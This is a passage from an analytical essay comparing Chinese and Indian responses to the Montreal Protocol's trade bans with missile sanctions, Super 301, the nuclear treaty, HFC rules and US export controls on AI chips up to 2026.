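The best support for this objection comes from Maneka Gandhi, who said of the treaty in July 1990 that "some years later we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions". Rajan takes this as evidence that Indian officials expected the pressure to become irresistible eventually, and so saw little reason to hold out for more than rich countries were offering in London.

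The remark also fits the model. As more countries joined, s would rise and India would lose more by staying out. The members would also need India less and have less reason to pay it. India's bargaining power was probably near its peak in June 1990, when it and China were the last large developing countries that had not said they would join. But Gandhi was defending a deal she had just negotiated, and it helped her to suggest that India would have got a worse one later.

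The example of the towns around the lake makes the objection more precise. Suppose it would cost Sedge 100 to give up its curing salt, and the other towns would pay up to 200 to save the fish. Without a boycott, Sedge can wait and might get 150. Now suppose a boycott would cost it 80. Sedge is then in a hurry and settles for 100. It would have given up the salt in both cases, so the boycott did not force it to, but Sedge got 50 less than it might have without one.

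Something like this may have happened to India. The trade threat probably didn't decide whether India joined, but it may well have reduced what India was willing to hold out for, such as a firmer promise of technology. That is pressure, even alongside generous payments, but India still had a choice. It refused the treaty in 1989, got most of the amendments it wanted, and then waited two more years without any obvious penalty. Rajan also found no evidence that rich countries used India's economic crisis to force it to change its position.

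Rich countries had their own reason not to rely on pressure. They needed developing countries to keep cooperating for decades, and Rajan argues that they therefore wanted willing members. A government that joined only under pressure could still neglect to count its factories or police its imports.

There is less evidence about China's decision. Its ministries worried about the trade bans, but none of the officials Zhao interviewed is on record as saying that the bans left China no choice. China also had stronger reasons than India to want what the treaty offered.

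Even South Korea did not complain of coercion in Nairobi in June 1991, though it had the best case for doing so because it faced large losses outside the treaty and got neither money nor extra time when it joined. According to UNEP, its delegation warned that sharp cuts could cause serious unemployment and social unrest in "young industrial countries", said that it had passed the necessary laws anyway, and then asked for technology and money.

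## Missile and trade sanctions on China and India in the same years

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991. Eleven days later, the United States imposed sanctions on China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a state-owned rocket company. The United States imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency, ISRO, on 6 May 1992, and India joined the protocol six weeks later. The sanctions dates come from a US State Department list, *Sanctions imposed under*.

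One explanation for why China and India accepted the ozone trade bans is that no great power was competing over the chemicals. If that mattered, the two governments should have reacted more bitterly to restrictions in the same years on things that powers do compete over, such as rockets. On the whole they did, but India also reacted bitterly to an American threat over insurance, so a lack of rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

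### China and the sanctions of 1989

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The next month the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the largest Western economies and Japan, agreed in Paris to suspend arms sales to China, suspend high-level contacts and postpone new World Bank loans.

Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, said the decision to impose sanctions immediately made him think of 1900, when eight foreign powers invaded China (*We are working to revitalize the Chinese nation*, reprinted in China Daily, 2010). In another speech, he said that a few developed Western countries "wish to monopolize the world" (reprinted in China Daily, 2010). He called China's human rights record a "pretext" for attacking its sovereignty. By December 1989, officials were blaming the protests on a decades-old Western plot to undermine communist governments,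 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crackdown Leaves China Isolated on World Scene*. Deng did not follow these complaints of containment with a list of terms. He told former American president Richard Nixon that China would not beg for the sanctions to end even if they lasted a hundred years, according to a transcript from the USC US-China Institute.

The G7 countries were also the ozone treaty's main sponsors and would pay most of its Fund's budget. China's position on ozone hardly changed after the killings of June 1989, though it should have hardened if China had come to see every Western restriction as hostile. China was asking for a fund before the killings and kept asking until June 1990, when it promised to recommend joining. Twelve days after the London meeting ended, Deng (1990), in *China Will Never Allow Other Countries To Interfere In Its Internal Affairs*, still said of the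 countries behind the sanctions that "they have no right to do so".

So China could deeply distrust a group of governments and still join a treaty they sponsored. The sanctions may even have made it more likely to join. Zhao and Ortolano list a wish to look cooperative among China's reasons for joining, and a government that the West was shunning had more reason than usual to want that. But there is no direct evidence that Chinese officials linked the sanctions to the treaty.

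### India refuses to negotiate under Super 301

Super 301, a clause in a 1988 American trade law, required the US government to name countries with unfair trade barriers and threaten them with penalties if they kept the barriers. In May 1989 the United States named Japan, Brazil and India. In April 1990 it removed Japan and Brazil from the list but kept India. It wanted India to open its insurance market, where the state had a monopoly, and to relax its limits on foreign investment.

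The Indian commerce minister, Arun Nehru, answered in parliament on 4 May 1990. He called the American action "manifestly unfair" and reminded members that his predecessor had called it an encroachment on India's sovereignty (Lok Sabha, *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance*, 1990). He said India could not negotiate over its basic economic policies "under threat of retaliation". The opposition agreed, and one of its members, P. Chidambaram, asked why Japan had escaped despite a $50 billion trade surplus with the United States, when India's was well under $1 billion.

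In the upper house on 10 May, Sukomal Sen called the threat "imperialist pressure", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Demand for a Statement on I.M.F. Meeting* (1990). Another member, Yashwant Sinha, thought the Americans saw the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe as a triumph for their own system, and that they could not understand why India still clung to state controls.

That same week, from 9 to 11 May, Indian delegates were in Geneva negotiating over the ozone fund, even though the treaty's members had been required since January to ban CFC imports from non-members. The Indian government was negotiating despite this trade threat while refusing to do so under the other.

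Super 301 singled out India, whereas the ozone bans applied to every country outside the treaty. The United States was accuser, judge and beneficiary under Super 301, while India was helping to rewrite the ozone bans. Nehru also objected that insurance and investment law were for India alone to decide, which India could hardly say about a gas that spreads around the world. The ozone treaty's members were also offering money, while the United States was offering only to drop its threat.

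The dispute over selling insurance in India involved no military advantage, but India's government still complained of coercion and refused to negotiate, a stronger step than any it took over ozone. This suggests that a threat from a single country, aimed at one target's domestic laws, can provoke such a complaint even without strategic rivalry.

### Missile parts for Pakistan

The sanctions on Great Wall concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, to limit exports of rockets that could carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres or more, and their parts. The regime is not a treaty, but American law punishes foreign companies that trade in the items it restricts. In April 1991 the Wall Street Journal reported that China was selling Pakistan a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead, according to *Bombs from Beijing*,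 a Wisconsin Project study of Chinese arms exports. The US government concluded that year that China had transferred parts for the M-11, a short-range missile (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*).

China then gave in, at least formally, by promising in February 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions on 1 March. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2002) lists the promise among several steps China took to calm American concerns.

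In August 1993 the United States decided that China had sent Pakistan M-11 technology again, and imposed new sanctions. China called them a "naked hegemonic act", according to a news agency report archived on the website Sikh Heritage Education. Its vice foreign minister, Liu Huaqiu, said that China would now reconsider its 1992 promise, because that promise had depended on the United States lifting the first sanctions. The United States waived the new sanctions in November 1994, after the two governments reached another agreement.

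The test from the tannery example was whether a restriction ends when the target complies. By that test, these sanctions look like coercion, not containment. The United States wanted China to stop selling missiles, and twice lifted the penalty when China promised to. China still accused it of hegemony. A target may therefore doubt the stated purpose of sanctions even if complying would end them, especially when one rival decides alone whether it has complied. Under the ozone treaty, the ban on China ended automatically when it joined, without needing any American official's approval.

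### A rocket engine for India

In 1990 ISRO agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's space trading agency. India wanted them to launch heavy satellites. The United States said the deal broke the missile regime's rules, and in May 1992 it banned American trade in the technology with both agencies for two years.

The rocket engines were of doubtful military value because they took so long to prepare. Girilal Jain, in *India should support US on rocket technology ban*, put the time at three months. Jain nonetheless suspected that the ban was part of a wider American effort to stop India becoming a nuclear power.

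Members of parliament discussed the matter on 12 May, five weeks before India joined the ozone treaty. George Fernandes complained of containment, saying the United States had concluded that India "should not be allowed to make progress" (Lok Sabha, 1992). Jaswant Singh said that trade and technology had become instruments of coercion. He also suggested a commercial motive, asking whether the Americans had earlier tried to sell India the same engine at an excessive price. European chemical firms had made a similar charge about Du Pont before Montreal. Several members wanted India to cancel joint naval exercises with the United States.

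The government was more restrained. Margaret Alva, the minister who replied, promised to protect India's "national honour" and said that the space programme was peaceful and the deal within the rules. In March 1994 the government told parliament that it had reservations about "adhoc and discriminatory export controls" (Rajya Sabha (1994)). Maneka Gandhi had also called the original ozone treaty "discriminatory". From official language alone, India would seem to have had the same complaint about the export controls as about the ozone treaty.

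India joined the ozone treaty two years after its members had rewritten the terms, but it stayed out of the missile regime until 2016 and built its own engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014. One would expect a government that sees a restriction as containment to hold out for a long time and try to become self-sufficient. P. V. Narasimha Rao, the prime minister, told the Lok Sabha in 1992 that temporary difficulties in buying technology could be a "boon", because they gave India an extra urge to develop its own (Sikh Heritage Education). But ISRO's chairman called the guidelines "arbitrary" and said that India could not be self-reliant in these engines because making them dependable would take so much work (Sikh Heritage Education (1992)).

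Joining the regime might have helped, at least with other suppliers. A French space agency official said membership was necessary for rocket cooperation with France (Sikh Heritage Education). But existing members decide whom to admit, and none has to sell a new member anything. Any state could join the ozone treaty by depositing a document, and the treaty's members had promised to help with the technology.

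The United States also publicly urged the regime's other members to sanction ISRO, and India's government later said it knew of none that had (Sikh Heritage Education). However, France was refusing to sell rocket technology, and Britain had hinted that it might follow the American lead (Down To Earth's *Successful launch* (1992)).

### The treaty India would not join

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967, and requires every other member to have none. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up the option of having nuclear weapons. Narasimha Rao said in September 1993 that India supported non-proliferation but objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have nots" (Sikh Heritage Education).

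In the tannery example, the equivalent would be a lake agreement that lets the first towns to use the salt keep using it and forbids Sedge to start. Those towns promise to work towards giving it up, as the five nuclear powers do in the treaty, but they set no date.

India's objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closely resembles the one it made in March 1989 to the permanent gap between Indian and American CFC allowances. The ozone treaty's members closed that gap in London. The nuclear powers have never closed the gap between what the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them and what it allows other countries, and India has still not joined it.

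China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, nine months after it joined the Montreal Protocol and in the same month that the United States lifted the first missile sanctions. China was under American pressure over proliferation, but the treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons. India, which would have had to give up the option of building them, refused to join. Nuclear weapons are among the most strategic technologies, yet China accepted a treaty on them, so the terms for each country mattered as well as the subject.

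### What differed

| Measure | Who imposed it | Military value | How the target could end it | Substitutes | Did the senders give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone trade bans | All members | Some | By joining | Yes, with a fund | Yes, by 2000 |
| Sanctions on China, 1989 | The G7 | Partly, through arms sales | No agreed way | Not relevant | No |
| Super 301 | United States | None | By changing its laws | Not relevant | Not relevant |
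| Sanctions on Great Wall | United States | High | By promising to stop exports | Not relevant | No |
| Sanctions on ISRO | United States | Disputed | By cancelling the deal, or waiting two years | None for two decades | No |
| Nuclear treaty | Its members | Very high | By renouncing nuclear weapons | None for a weapon | No |

The ISRO sanctions differ from the ozone bans in nearly every respect, so this one case can't show which differences mattered. India may have resented the sanctions because rockets have military uses, because the United States acted alone, because India had no other supplier, or because the United States kept this kind of rocket engine for itself.

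The other cases separate these factors a little. India complained of coercion under Super 301, although no military technology was involved. China had a way to get the Great Wall sanctions lifted and used it, but still protested. The nuclear treaty has many members and was open to India, which refused to join. So removing the military value, offering a way out or acting through a broad treaty was not enough on its own to satisfy the target country. The ozone treaty had most or all of these advantages, and also offered money and a ten-year delay.

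This is consistent with the idea that the absence of rivalry helped, but it doesn't show how much, because there are only six measures to compare and six or seven causes that mostly occur together. The sample is also biased, because restrictions that provoked speeches are easier to find than ones the target quietly accepted.

The column on what the senders gave up matters because a government that suspects containment has to explain why its rivals would inflict the same loss on themselves first. In the ozone case, the rich countries were ending their own use of the chemicals ten years before they asked India to. A suspicious government might answer, as Indian officials did, that its rivals own the substitutes, but that objection is mainly about prices.

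### CFCs and halons had military uses too

The ozone treaty restricted chemicals with military and nuclear uses, so it is wrong to say that it was easy because refrigerants are harmless household goods. Rajan lists "essential strategic uses" of CFCs in India's defence, atomic energy and space programmes. Halons put out fires in tanks and military aircraft, CFC solvents cleaned precision electronics, and one of the CFCs in the original treaty cooled the American plants that enriched uranium. In the same months that India's space programme lost access to American technology, it was therefore also losing a chemical it used.

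Yet India showed no sign of treating the chemicals as a strategic matter. Its main amendments included no special provision for military users. One reason may be that the treaty limited production and trade but let armies keep using the halon they already had. The London meeting also allowed members to approve further production of halons after 2000 for essential uses with no adequate alternative. And India imported all its halon 1301, so its armed forces risked losing their supply sooner if India stayed out of the treaty than if it joined.

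The effect on the balance of power probably mattered more. If the United States keeps a rocket engine and denies it to India, the gap between them grows. Halons are also useful to armies, which use them to put out fires in tanks, but countries don't compete to have more of them. If both countries give them up, each has to find a substitute, and neither gains much over the other.

### The Soviet Union was a member

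The Soviet Union, the United States' greatest rival, belonged to the ozone treaty from the start and was due to help pay for the Multilateral Fund. The two governments cooperated over CFCs while still pointing nuclear missiles at each other, which supports the view that countries can be rivals in general without being rivals over a particular chemical.

The Cold War was already ending when the Montreal Protocol was signed. Three months later, in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, so they could also cooperate on weapons, at least where both sides gave them up. Some of the goodwill in the ozone talks may have come from better relations rather than from anything special about refrigerants.

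The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, after China had joined the Montreal Protocol but before India did. In the debate of May 1992, Fernandes argued that the United States was trying to suppress India now that the other superpower had gone. India still joined the protocol the following month. Its government had probably decided to join earlier, so the timing shows only that anger over the rocket engine did not stop it.

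Neither China nor India was close to being the United States' equal at the time. Their economies were far smaller, and American officials worried more about what the two countries might build or sell to others than about being overtaken. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a near-equal competitor would respond to a ban like the ozone treaty's, the situation that later arose over AI chips.

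### Taiwan, which could not join

Taiwan exported refrigerators and electronics, but it could not join the Montreal Protocol, because the United Nations and most governments recognise Beijing as China's only government. It also could not qualify for the ten-year delay or for money from the Fund. If the trade bans applied to Taiwan, it would be penalised for not joining a treaty it could not join.

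GATT's exception for measures that protect life or health rules out arbitrary discrimination between countries "where the same conditions prevail". In a memo on GATT's trade rules, Ian Fletcher, an official at Britain's trade department, argued that a government's policy on CFCs counts as one of those conditions. Members could therefore restrict trade with Taiwan, as with any other outsider, if its policy fell short of the Protocol's. If they restricted trade with other GATT members for that reason, they would have to treat Taiwan the same way. But the Protocol itself would not require restrictions on Taiwan, because its trade article deals with states, so each government would be acting on its own.

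Under this reading, Taiwan could keep its trade by matching the treaty's cuts, without needing diplomatic recognition. The Protocol's exemption for non-members that complied was less useful to Taiwan, because the members, which included China from 1991, had to approve it for a "State", a word Beijing could hardly have accepted for Taiwan. If members had still refused Taiwan's goods after it made all the cuts, Taiwan would have had stronger grounds to complain of containment than China or India ever had over ozone.

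## 1993 to 2026: objections to the ozone treaty's trade rules after accession

Less than two years after India joined the treaty, its CFC manufacturers began to organise against it. They wanted to sell CFCs to other developing members and thought rich countries were keeping that market for themselves. They were no longer objecting to the bans on trade with non-members.

### "Basic domestic needs"

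Many developing members had no CFC factories. The treaty let rich countries exceed their production limits to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing members, but it did not settle whether India or the rich countries would supply the members without factories.

Indian companies made about 3,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and could make almost 20,000 by 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Here comes the ozone brigade* (1994). They exported 2,000 tonnes a year to South and West Asia at $1,100 a tonne, or $2.2 million a year. In February 1994 the four main producers revived a dormant trade association and began briefing India's delegates.

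They objected mainly to the size of the rich countries' allowance, which they said a meeting in Bangkok in November 1993 had raised from 10% to 15% of 1986 output. The original treaty already allowed 15%, but only from 1998, so the change may have been mostly in timing. If rich countries made about as much as they used in 1986, 15% would be roughly 155,000 tonnes, more than all developing countries consumed that year. V. K. Jain, managing director of Gujarat Fluorochemicals, thought the only possible motive was "to further marginalise our area of trade".

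In May 1995, members meeting in Nairobi discussed narrowing the meaning of "basic domestic needs". Down To Earth's *Protocol prattles* (1995) reports that the change would have given rich countries a monopoly on exports to developing countries without a CFC industry. Before the next meeting, in July, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote separately to developed countries, developing countries, and the developing countries that imported the chemicals. Rich countries argued that exports like India's were slowing the phase-out elsewhere. Nath called this absurd, said the new definition would be unjust and limit importers' choice, and asked the Group of 77 for a joint counter-proposal.

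In one respect this dispute was closer to containment than anything in 1989, because India had already joined and the restriction would still have applied to it. But Nath accused rich countries of seeking markets for their companies rather than trying to keep India weak, and he made a counterproposal. The rich countries also had a reasonable argument that a producer could use the ten-year delay to build up exports of chemicals that everyone had agreed to give up.

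The consolidated text in the Czech Ministry of the Environment's *The Vienna Convention* (2025) still includes the phrase in Article 5. Members were still arguing about it in November 2006, when Canada proposed a tighter cap on CFC production for these needs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 2 November 2006*, 2006).

The harshest language came from outside government. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* reports that Indian companies that had failed to get a licence to make HFC-134a could not apply to the Fund either, because they had no technology agreement. Experts meeting at the World Bank had also suggested that new plants made no economic sense, particularly in developing countries that used less than 15,000 tonnes a year. The article includes the question of whether the treaty was meant to drive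 developing countries "back to the pre-industrial age". That is close to a complaint of containment, but the question was rhetorical, and the experts' argument about scale would apply to any small market.

### Manmohan Singh's speech in New Delhi

India hosted the treaty members' annual meeting in 2006. On 2 November the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, criticised the treaty's trade restrictions in his *Address at the High level Segment of the 18th Meeting of Parties* (2006). He said a provision allowing trade restrictions "to ensure compliance" was "a source of concern", according to Reuters' *Indian PM Slams Ozone Pact over Trade Sanctions*. He said countries should keep their commitments, but trade restrictions were "not advisable" because they might hurt growth and the fight against poverty (Rediff's *PM against trade curbs in Montreal Protocol* (2006)).

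The objection came at an odd time, because India had been a member for 14 years, the bans on trade with non-members did not affect it, and it had to enforce them itself. Singh was probably worried about the precedent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists his remark among the lessons he drew from the treaty, and he went on to say of environmental treaties in general: "Let us not seek trade advantages through the instrument of environmental treaties."

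Singh said that such advantages would cancel what developing countries had gained in the World Trade Organization (WTO), the successor to GATT. A WTO member gets access to foreign markets by opening its own. If its partners can later use an environmental treaty to shut out the same goods, it can lose that access after having opened its market to get it. The ozone treaty restricted trade only with countries that had not joined, but a treaty on another subject might shut out India's goods.

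He was also unhappy about technology transfer, as Indian ministers had been since 1989. Oneindia's *'Don't seek trade gains through environ pacts'* (2006) reports his view that it had not happened "to any significant extent". He meant that developing countries should be able to make and improve the equipment themselves, not just buy it and receive some training.

On 18 December, six weeks after Prime Minister Singh's speech, a member of parliament asked whether India had objected to trade-related matters at the meeting. Namo Narain Meena, a junior environment minister who had addressed the meeting after Singh, answered "No, Sir" (Lok Sabha's *Montreal Protocol* (2006)). He may have meant that India's delegation had made no formal objection. In 1989 India had drafted amendments and gathered support for them. Singh's dislike of the trade restrictions was probably sincere, but in 2006 India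 did not act on it beyond his speech.

### Kigali: two timetables and a later trade ban

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, replaced CFCs in many products. They do almost no harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the treaty's members agreed to cut them too, and for the first time put China and India on different timetables:

| | Most rich countries | China's group | India's group |
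|---|---|---|---|
| Years that set the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| First year at half the baseline or less | 2029 | 2040 | 2047 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Most developing countries are in China's group. As with CFCs, a country that uses more in its baseline years is allowed to use more afterwards. India's last baseline year is 2026.

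The Kigali Amendment bans importing HFCs from non-parties and exporting HFCs to them. A country that belongs to the ozone treaty but has not accepted the limits on HFCs counts as a non-party for this purpose. A member therefore faces the threat of a trade ban again whenever the treaty adds a new group of chemicals.

The HFC amendment's trade bans come much later in the process than the CFC import ban did. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, but its trade bans start only on 1 January 2033, according to the UN's treaty record. That is five years after the last group of developing members, which includes India, has to freeze its HFC consumption. The CFC import ban began in 1990, more than nine years before developing members had to freeze their CFC consumption. China and India both ratified the amendment in 2021, more than 11 years before its trade bans start, so the bans are unlikely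 to have hurried them.

### Why China and India parted ways

China and India both initially refused to deal with HFCs under an ozone treaty. China agreed to do so in June 2013, after talks with the United States. India was still resisting at the members' meeting later that year, with support from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, according to Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol*. China had backed about half of India's interventions since 2009, but backed none at that meeting. An interviewee in Yang's *Growing Apart* (2023) said India felt "betrayed".

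Yang's main explanation is that China's industry exported more of its output than India's did. China sold about a third of the world's exported air conditioners, and rich countries were starting to turn away from HFCs. In 2011, for example, the European Union banned a common HFC from the air conditioning of new car models. Chinese chemical companies formed partnerships with American firms to make substitutes. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese makers of cooling equipment received $53.5 million from the Multilateral Fund and spent most of it converting production lines to propane. India's companies sold mainly at home, in a market they expected to grow by 10 to 12% a year, and the largest of them had just tripled its capacity to make HFCs.

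Exports can't explain everything, because China's government chose to freeze in 2024, while most of the industry preferred a date between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024. Yang attributes this choice to a political system that lets the government overrule industry. India's government consulted companies and research groups, and took a position between theirs.

*Splitting the South* (Stokes, Giang and Selin, 2016) reports that India also worried that the change was a way for developed countries to profit from selling substitutes. In 2015 India proposed to freeze only in 2031, but it later settled for 2028. It also asked rich countries to pay the full cost of conversion, not just the extra cost. Yang points out that the patents on HFO-1234yf, a leading substitute, were due to expire between 2025 and 2029. The delay therefore gave India some of what it had wanted from technology transfer,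 because its companies could soon make the chemical without a licence if they had the know-how.

By Yang's account, fear of being left behind in markets, technology and aid finally moved Indian companies and officials more than foreign pressure did. If they had thought the amendment was meant to hold India back, they would have had less reason to fear missing out on it.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

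In May 2018, scientists reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The increase was nearly twice India's CFC output in 1989, and researchers later traced more than half of it to eastern China.

Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then secretly bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers and found that foam makers were using CFC-11 again. The agency suspected that stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had pushed up the substitute's price. It named 18 companies and handed out its report at the members' meeting in July.

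China's delegation praised the *Nature* study but condemned the campaigners' "baseless accusations against a fellow party". Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and discovered two illegal production sites. In November China told the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It later invited the campaigners to China to discuss enforcement, and in 2024 it raised the penalties.

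The two sites accounted for only 29.9 tonnes, about 0.3% of the more than 10,000 tonnes a year that the campaigners had estimated China was emitting. Yang concludes from the small size of the illegal plants that there was no widespread return to CFC production, but this is hard to reconcile with the measurements. Either the inspectors missed most of the plants or the owners had already shut them. Emissions then fell sharply, so the crackdown seems to have worked even though it caught few people.

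The trade bans played no part, because China was a member. Other members had more leverage through the Fund, which has paid more to China than to any other country. Japan told the July meeting that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the current level if developing members were still making CFCs. China could now lose payments that had helped to bring it into the treaty.

### Did anyone complain of containment?

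China's angriest statements in 2018 concerned a campaign group's methods and the reputation of China's foam industry. China did not claim that protecting the ozone layer was a pretext, and it soon did most of what its critics wanted. It had reacted far more bitterly to the missile-related sanctions that the United States imposed in 1993.

A later dispute came closer to an objection to the trade rules. Since 2022, scientists have detected unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. In 2024 the United States proposed a decision on these emissions, China submitted its own draft, and the members agreed on a final text. The scholar Yang writes that the process showed how China "was targeted". That is Yang's description, however, and China responded by negotiating over the wording.

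China also ratified the Kigali Amendment in June 2021, during a tariff war with the United States and 16 months before the United States ratified it. China would be unlikely to have ratified first if it had seen the amendment as an American tool for weakening China.

India's complaints throughout this period were about money, markets and patents. In November 2025 its delegation praised the treaty's "grace period" (Government of India, *Statement by India*, 2025). It warned that many of the newest substitutes are flammable or toxic, and asked members to consider such difficulties when planning the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. It did not object to the trade restrictions.

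## 2022 to 2026: AI chip restrictions and the rivalry they belong to

China regularly describes American restrictions on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems, as an attempt to hold it back. It is not on record as saying this about the ozone treaty's trade bans. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI. They never competed this way over refrigerants, which may have helped the ozone treaty. India's case is different because it is not a rival of the United States and wants to buy the chips.

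### From selling chips to renting them out

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It has widened them since 2022, though with several reversals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule:

- **October 2022.** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
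- **17 November 2023.** BIS starts to require licences for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm can no longer take delivery through a subsidiary abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this in May 2026.
- **13 January 2025.** In its last days, the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world's countries into three tiers. Companies have until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.
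- **13 May 2025.** The Trump administration says that it will withdraw the rule and will not enforce it.
- **15 January 2026.** BIS eases its licensing policy for some advanced chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The best chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the leading ones.
- **19 November 2026.** A new rule extends the controls to rented computing and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

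Each extension closed a way round the previous controls, such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Chinese company could also legally rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models there without importing any.

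Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

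The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over American chips even after they are sold. If the owner of a data centre abroad starts renting them to Chinese customers, the new use may need a licence, even if that owner had no part in the original purchase. The ozone treaty never gave its members this much power in other countries, and they could do nothing about the Indian contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq.

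### China's restrictions on minerals

China has answered with its own export controls. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply of these metals. In October 2025 it announced that it would also control some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over chips abroad.

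The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that autumn's trade deal announced that China would "effectively eliminate" these controls. But China only suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced that October, and it kept the licence requirement from April. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. Because China suspended the October controls rather than repealing them, it could still threaten to bring them back. In 1989 China and India could threaten only to make more CFCs, which would also have damaged the ozone layer that protected them.

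### What Beijing says

Chinese officials have made all three complaints. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, complained of unfairness, urging the United States to stop "discriminatory measures against China" (state news agency Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the rule on rented computing "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

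Guo's charge of suppression, which is a complaint of containment, fits the facts better than the charge of coercion, because the United States is not asking China to join or stop anything in return for the chips.

China's conduct supports the same conclusion. It has retaliated, and its commerce ministry threatened further "countermeasures" over the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It is also trying to become self-sufficient. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China only wanted the chips, it would probably buy all it could. However, Bessent is not a neutral source, and Chinese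 companies may have hesitated simply because the H200 is an older chip that comes with American conditions.

Some American politicians hardly dispute that the aim is to keep China behind. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". He said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

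The administration is less blunt. Bessent said the United States wanted to reduce its risks without separating the two economies, and described the American lead as a defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese AI models. These security worries are probably sincere. But when an army's strength depends partly on having better AI than its opponent, protecting national security is nearly the same as keeping a rival behind. China can therefore object to the controls as containment even if it believes what American officials say.

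### India, a buyer in the second tier

The restrictions have been much milder for India. The Diffusion Rule gave 18 American allies nearly free access to chips, put India in a middle tier with most of the world, and kept China in the bottom tier. India's basic allowance was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A middle-tier government could double its allowance by agreeing to align its export controls with American ones. This offer, which China did not get, was something like the ozone treaty's better terms for countries that joined.

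The rule never bound India, because the Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. India is not one of the five countries BIS added to the licensing list in November 2026.

In official statements, India has spoken as a customer for American AI technology. In a joint statement in February 2025, while the Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump promised to work harder on export controls and reduce barriers to technology transfer. They also promised a plan for building large American AI facilities in India. Any complaint here is about unfairness, similar to the one behind Maneka Gandhi's request in 1990. A joint statement is weak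 evidence of a grievance, since the United States had to approve every word. But India would hardly have invited American companies to build its AI infrastructure if it thought the United States wanted to keep it weak.

India has reason to worry about depending on American chips. The Biden administration limited how many it could buy and the Trump administration lifted the limit, and India had no vote on either decision. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries as a group could veto changes to the cuts. If a future American government brought back the tiers, India might complain more loudly, especially since it remembers losing the Russian rocket engines. So far, India's response to the chip restrictions has been closer to its position on ozone than to China's response to the restrictions.

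### A restriction that China cannot end by complying

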